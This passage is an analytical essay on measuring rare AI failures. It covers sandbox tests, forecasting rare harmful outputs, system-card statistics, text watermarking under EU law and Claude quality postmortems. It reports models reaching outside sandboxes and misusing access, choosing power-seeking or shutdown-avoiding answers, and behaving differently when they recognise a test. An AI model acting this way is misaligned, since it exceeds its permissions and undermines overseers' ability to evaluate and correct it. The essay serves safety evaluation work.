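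This breakdown is by severity, so it doesn't show whether the same scenarios fail every time. O’Rahilly and Kaviani also examine what made reaching outside and misuse more likely, which is closer to what someone repairing a sandbox needs. But 杨's account doesn't give the number of runs per scenario, and a rate alone cannot show whether the same scenarios keep failing. If the 3.1% refers to about 1,700 scenarios, it amounts to about 53. If the scenarios are divided evenly among the 26 sandboxes, each sandbox accounts for 3.8% of the total. The entire 3.1% could then come from one sandbox in which the model used outside resources four times in five, or from a small risk spread over all 26.

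Because of the same uncertainty, the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance in tests of this size. The two models may still fail in different places, so a company replacing one with the other could run into a new problem. Publishing the rate for each sandbox, with the number of runs, would let the company check for this.

The test provides some evidence on remedies. Stating the sandbox's rules in the model's instructions, and telling it to stop and report when it lacked permission, cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's summary reports the best case, "up to 96%". Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command brought misuse down to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that none of these rates measures the risk in real use, and that these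 safeguards are no substitute for a properly configured sandbox.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A chatbot may answer billions of requests, far more than any test includes. If a test of 1,000 requests finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows millions of failures in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure.

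The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe if someone tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%. The researchers estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the query, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a specific harmful answer.

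Next, they look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the riskiest query one would expect to see among n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d × log n

where c and d are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend it to larger numbers.

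Here is an invented example for two versions of a model, using two points on each line instead of ten.

| Number of queries | Riskiest query, old version | Riskiest query, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.5% | 13% |

The new version looks safer than the old one in a test of 100 queries and the same in a test of 1,000. But its risk grows faster with the number of queries, and at 100,000 queries its riskiest query should be more than twice as likely to cause a failure as the old version's.

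The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with another AI model writing up to 100,000 queries for each. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, was less accurate. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

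They also forecast two quantities that correspond to the two meanings of a failure rate. One is the share of queries that cause the behaviour routinely, for example more than half the time. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, though no query is dangerous by itself. Jones and colleagues found that this overall risk can indeed be high when no single query has a high elicitation probability. Blocking the worst queries would then do little good.

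In a second experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or health assistant. They forecast which prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick answers that sought power or avoided shutdown. The forecasts missed the true probability by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

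The method's main weakness is that the test queries must resemble the real ones. People trying to misuse a model change their approach when an attempt fails, and the experiments did not cover that. The experiments also did not go beyond a thousandfold increase in scale, so a forecast for a billion queries would extend the line further than anyone has checked. Because the line is fitted to only ten queries, a different sample might give quite a different forecast. Still, when a test finds no failures, using this method is better than reporting a failure rate of zero.

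### What system cards report in 2026

Recent system cards contain some breakdowns of results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its overall performance on misuse, user wellbeing and bias as "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5, then names the areas that changed. In longer conversations, the model handled the topic of biological weapons more safely, but surveillance and influence operations less safely. Its answers to single requests were slightly less safe, mainly on illegal drugs and similar substances. When tested as an agent, it helped with more legitimate security tasks than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused the fewest malicious ones. A single refusal rate would have hidden that the model's tendency to comply was useful on legitimate tasks and harmful on malicious ones.

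The card's summary describes most of these differences in words rather than numbers. "Slightly lower" could mean a loss of 0.2 points or 3 points. The card describes the election integrity result as "within the margin of error", which could come from a precise test or a very imprecise one. The columns for the interval and the minimum detectable effect would show how large each difference is and how precisely it was measured.

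Some of the other figures combine very different cases. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 in a million. Each user's risk would be tiny if these actions were spread over all kinds of work, but if they all came from one kind of job that made up 200 of the million completions, nearly half of that job's completions could have gone wrong.

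Reporting a safety filter's results by subject can reveal differences that an overall figure hides. Pogorelec reports that in early tests, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than those on its predecessor. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity but only about 40% for biology, so the overall figure overstates how much the change helped biologists.

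For dangerous abilities, the best result matters more than the average, since one workable plan for a weapon is enough. The Mythos 5.2 card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives an upper limit on the scores in one biology exercise, stating that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The same card reports some results as the share of transcripts that reach a threshold. In an automated audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The threshold also hides whether the other 57% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 1 or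 5. Reporting the rate of bad behaviour separately for high-scoring and low-scoring transcripts would help, but it could not isolate the effect of awareness, because the scenarios that seem artificial may also give the model the strongest incentive to misbehave.

### Releasing results item by item

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in the journal Science that AI researchers should publish results for each test item as well as breakdowns of their averages. The main advantage is that outsiders can then examine subsets of the results that the developer never considered. If the old and new versions of a model answered the same items, outsiders can also count the answers that went from right to wrong, as Dutta and colleagues did for compressed models. In 2026, Nemecek and colleagues made a similar proposal, asking Anthropic to publish matched outputs with Claude's watermark on and off.

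A useful record would have one line per answer, listing the prompt's identifier and slices, the model version, the run number, the score, and who or what assigned the score. For a watermark evaluation, it should also identify the key without revealing it. The run numbers would let anyone work out whether a 3% failure rate was spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few.

Releasing the prompts can spoil a test, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. For safety tests, releasing the prompts with their scores would also show people which requests get past a model's safeguards. A developer can instead publish only the identifiers, slices and scores. Outsiders could still count changed answers and calculate standard errors, but they could not define their own slices. For quality tests, the developer could publish the text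 of half the prompts and keep the rest private. If later models did much better on the published half, that would suggest they had seen it in training.

If the text is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an outside evaluator. Anthropic did this with some of its cybersecurity transcripts, which it shared with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. While gathering the material, staff noticed a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. These came from tests with internet access and included the fourth incident.

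Another objection is that nobody reads long tables. The Mythos 5.2 card already has sections numbered as deep as 6.6.4.9, and a hundred more rows might hide a loss on poems as well as an average does. The detailed results should therefore go in a data file. The first page needs only the overall difference, the slices with clear losses, and any high-risk slice that the test was too small to check. In the invented results above, these would be the overall row, poems and requests in Zulu. The developer should choose the high-risk slices in advance, or it will be tempted to feature whichever did well.

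Privacy limits what a developer can publish from live use. Item-level results should come from prompts written for the test or donated by users who agreed to their release. For real traffic, the developer can publish totals for slices above a minimum size, but overlapping slices can still reveal one person's data. If one table covers 100 users who wrote in Zulu and another covers the 99 of them who never asked about their health, subtracting the second table's totals from the first's reveals how the remaining person rated their answers. Assigning each user to only one published slice prevents this, but the published results are less detailed.

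## Deciding what to do when a small group loses

If a developer finds that a change has made the system worse on sonnets, or cannot rule that out, it can withdraw the change, exempt the affected task, let users opt out, repair the method, or keep the change and tell people what they will lose.

Withdrawing a change makes most sense when it is easy to reverse. Deleting a line from a model's standing instructions takes minutes, whereas undoing a round of training also undoes whatever it improved. Exempting the affected group keeps the benefit for everyone else, but software has to recognise the affected requests. It can turn off a decoding rule for poetry requests, but a developer can exempt poets from a change in training only by keeping the old model running for them. Repairing the change takes time, and the repair needs its own test. Keeping the change can be right when it prevents something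 worse, as with a filter on dangerous biology, but users can work around a loss only if they know about it.

An opt-out leaves the decision to users, many of whom never change the default. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could switch back, and Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them, but most stayed on medium. Some may have preferred it. Still, customers told Anthropic they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and choose the faster one for simple tasks, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

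### Repairing a watermark

The known weakness of SynthID-Text is that it makes several answers to the same prompt too similar. The most direct fix is to extend repeated context masking to all the answers a user requests. This masking samples the next token without the watermark whenever a four-token context recurs. If the software stores its contexts across ten versions of a poem, the opening word is watermarked only in the first version, so any two versions are no more likely to open with the same word than they would be without a watermark.

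This repair weakens the mark. If a third of the contexts in a later draft have already come up, a third of its words carry no mark, and reliable detection takes a longer passage. Someone who revised one text many times could end up with a barely marked draft. The repair also does nothing for two strangers who send the same prompt, unless the software stores everyone's contexts, and then the most common phrases would go unmarked everywhere. Changing the key more often would help strangers too, but a detector would have to try every key, which raises the chance of a false match.

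Another idea is to mark only some words. *SpARK* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to choose them. One marks the word after each verb, or after another part of speech, and the other picks positions with a hash function. The detector looks only at those positions, so the unmarked words don't dilute the evidence. *SpARK* reports high detectability and better text than earlier methods on long answers and summaries. Its main comparison was with six red–green schemes, with settings chosen to detect more than 99% of marked texts.

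This may be a good fix for a red–green watermark, but it would be a poor replacement for SynthID-Text. At each marked position, the model can use only green words. If half of all words are green and the scheme marks 15 words of a 150-word poem, the model will lose its first choice in seven or eight places. Many slight nudges might harm a poem less than eight forced substitutions. A provider could instead run the non-distortionary tournament at fewer positions. Each answer would keep its expected quality, and the set of answers would regain some variety, but the mark would again be weaker.

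### What EU law allows

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", given its cost and the limits of each type of content (quoted in Edwards, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, 2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

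A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, describes one way to comply. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that signing is not a safe harbour, because national regulators can still investigate what a signatory does.

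The Code leaves some room for repairs. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Code prescribes no single marking technique. According to Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a watermark alone is enough for free-form text, and the reliability requirements are looser for texts under 200 tokens. Most sonnets are about that length or shorter, so a provider could probably mark them lightly, but it could not leave them unmarked. The quality requirements that Gleiss Lutz lists all concern the mark, such as how well it survives editing, and none covers how well the marked text reads.

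There is less room for exemptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) are not binding but should shape enforcement. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists the outputs they exempt from marking: source code, translations, captions and other short outputs, and standard editing that doesn't change the substance. Text that stays inside an organisation, behind safeguards such as access controls, is also exempt. Poetry is not on the list. The Act's more lenient treatment of artistic works covers the visible labels on deepfakes, not the hidden marks in text.

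None of these exemptions depends on what the user wants, so a general opt-out for people in the EU would probably break the law. It would also fit badly with the Code, which has providers forbid users from deliberately removing marks.

### Marking everyone, everywhere

Anthropic marks more text than the law requires. Under its current terms, it watermarks all text from supported models worldwide, in its own products and through cloud partners, and offers no opt-out. It has extended the mark to models as old as Claude Opus 3. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature or a similar setting, but Anthropic lists this as a limitation, not a choice for users.

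According to Mowshowitz, the practical reason for worldwide marking is that it is easier than separating EU traffic from the rest. There may also be a legal reason. Garina reports that, under the draft guidelines, the Act covers providers outside the EU if people use the output inside it. Someone might write a poem in Toronto and publish it in Dublin, so even an opt-out limited to countries outside the EU would carry some risk.

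Anthropic's mark can also end up in text that Claude only proofread or translated. Edwards describes fiction writers who fear that a mark would label their work as machine-written and ruin their reputations. This harm falls heavily on a small group, and no test of writing quality would detect it. Edwards defends Anthropic's approach as reasonable at scale, since the Act says when a mark is unnecessary but does not forbid one. For Edwards, the problem is mainly what third parties will assume. Anthropic warns that a mark does not prove Claude was the author. An exemption for proofreading would protect these writers better than a warning, and the guidelines appear to allow it, but it would be difficult to get software to tell a corrected manuscript from a rewritten one.

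### Weighing one group's loss against others' gain

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, ten of them poets, and its developer rates how well it serves each user on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer can release an update as it is or a repaired version that helps most users less.

| | Release as it stands | Release the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 990 other users | +2 | +1 |
| Each of 10 poets | −30 | +1 |
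| Total | +1,680 | +1,000 |
| Largest individual loss | 30 | 0 |

A developer who wants the greatest total benefit will release the update as it stands. The best argument for this is that it counts everyone equally. Someone who did not know which of the 1,000 users they would be could expect to gain 1.68 points from the original update and only 1 from the repaired one. A company also makes many changes, and if different people lose each time, choosing the larger total should leave nearly everyone ahead in the long run. This long-run argument fails if the same people keep losing, which could easily happen to poets if nobody tests poetry.

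A developer who gives priority to those who lose most will release the repaired version, because each poet stands to lose 30 points and nobody else would gain more than 2. No one experiences the total of 1,680 points, and a user who gets one point instead of two has a much weaker complaint than a poet whose tool has stopped working. The developer would make the same choice as long as a point lost counts for more than about 3.3 times as much as a point gained (980 ÷ 300), so losses don't need absolute priority.

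The users who lose most from an update are not always the worst served. If the poets started at 90 and everyone else at 40, the original update would leave the poets at 60 and the others at 42. A developer who cared most about the worst-served users would prefer the original update, despite the poets' loss. When an update harms people who write poor English, the users who lose most are more likely to also be the worst served.

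The principle of consent also favours the repaired version, since the original imposes a large loss on ten people who never agreed to it. The principle's main advantage is that it relies on what users know about their own purposes, which the developer's scores may miss. If an opt-out works, it can be better than both options in the table. The ten poets go back to the old version, the other 990 keep their two points, and the total is 1,980 with nobody worse off. The only drawback is that the developer has to run two versions.

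However, consent protects people only if they can recognise the harm, and someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may not. Consent also works badly when a change exists to protect others. A watermark is meant to help readers, and the people keenest to opt out would include those who want to hide their use of AI. For watermarks, stronger masking is therefore a better remedy than an opt-out, because it could reduce the poets' loss without letting everyone avoid the mark.

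### Changes made for other people's purposes

In the follow-up post on Daring Fireball, Gruber objects to these watermarks even if they do not lower quality, because companies apply them "secretly, behind users' backs". Gruber thinks a useful watermark is one that anyone can check. Other customers object more broadly. Mowshowitz quotes one who does not want to accept any alteration that fails to serve the customer's needs, "even if it's harmless", and who compares it to the copy protection on digital media.

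Mowshowitz replies that every model is the product of thousands or millions of decisions, many of them made for reasons other than what the customer wanted, such as satisfying the law or preventing harm. People ignore these decisions until one attracts attention, and then they get angry.

This is a good answer to the broader objection, which would also rule out safety filters, but a weaker answer to Gruber. Companies make many hidden choices, but that does not show they are entitled to. A watermark also differs from most of those choices because it reveals to other people that the customer used Claude, although Mowshowitz notes that it cannot be used to identify the user.

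Anthropic has at least announced the mark and published a list of the models that carry it. But its detector is still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and selected businesses, so most individual writers cannot check their own work. A public detector would answer much of Gruber's objection, but it would also let people trying to remove the mark check whether they had succeeded.

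### Faults that passed the tests

Some harms will appear only after release, whatever a developer decides beforehand. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The fault with the clearest figures began on 5 August 2025, when those systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also gives the 16% figure.

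The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. Suppose each user sends 100 requests, and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If each request is misrouted independently, hardly anyone has more than four misrouted requests. If requests come in conversations of 20 and all the requests in a conversation go to the same server, about 4% of users have at least 20 misrouted requests (1 − 0.992⁵). The overall rate is 0.8% in both cases, so a monitor needs to count bad answers per user as well as per request.

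The choice of denominator also affected how serious the problem sounded. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, the postmortem reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. These statements can both be true because the first counts requests and the second counts users. The misrouting rate peaked at 0.18% for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% for those who used Google's.

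Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day.

The 2026 account of Claude Code describes two more faults besides the lower default effort. One came from a change Anthropic made on 26 March, which was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Users who took long breaks could run into this every day, but those who finished each job in one sitting would never see it. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and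 use by staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Testing coding tasks separately would not have been enough to find it, because it depended on the length of the break.

The other fault was in an instruction meant to make Claude less long-winded. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no loss in several weeks of internal testing, and the instruction went live on 16 April. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

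The account does not give the number of evaluations or the margin of error, so chance could have produced some of that drop, though this is less likely because the drop appeared in both models. Anthropic was right to remove the instruction without waiting for more certainty, because removing it had little downside for users beyond some longer answers, while keeping it risked worse code.

### Watching for harm after release

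Anthropic says that it will now use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", or waiting times, for any change that might make its models less intelligent. In a gradual rollout, a developer might release a change to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits the number of people harmed, but it may not reveal harm concentrated in a small group. If a chatbot has a million users and 1,000 are poets, the 1% stage includes about ten poets, too few to show whether poems have got worse. The developer should therefore invite poets to try the change first. The waiting time should also suit the suspected harm, because a day is long enough to find a fault that appears after an hour's break, but flattery may take weeks to do damage.

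For each slice, the developer can then compare users of the new version with a group that stays on the old one, and set an alarm for losses. Suppose it checks 40 slices every week. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors will produce about one false alarm a week, and raising it to three standard errors cuts this to about three a year. Suppose also that each version gets 1,000 independent ratings of its poems each week, 80% of them good. With the higher threshold, the alarm would catch a 10-percentage-point drop in the first week more than 99% of the time. It would catch a 5-point drop 42% of the time in any one week and 89% of the time within four weeks.

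Keeping a group of EU users on unwatermarked text would probably break the law. A provider should still be able to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers in its own tests, because text that stays inside an organisation is exempt.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody was monitoring for. Anthropic credits users with making it possible to find the faults in both 2025 and 2026, particularly those who posted specific examples that staff could reproduce. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because confident and frequent users are more likely to complain, while others stop using the product without complaining or never realise that anything is wrong. Publicity also affects how many people complain. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024 without a comparable outcry, and Mowshowitz thinks that at least one person who thought Claude's writing was worse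 after the announcement was imagining it.

A staged rollout can reduce this last bias if users don't know which version they have. The developer can compare complaints per thousand users between the old and new versions, and any difference beyond chance must come from the change rather than the news about it. Staff can also run the prompts from individual complaints many times on both versions. If the new version does worse, they can test similar prompts to find out whether the fault affects one person's request or a whole slice.
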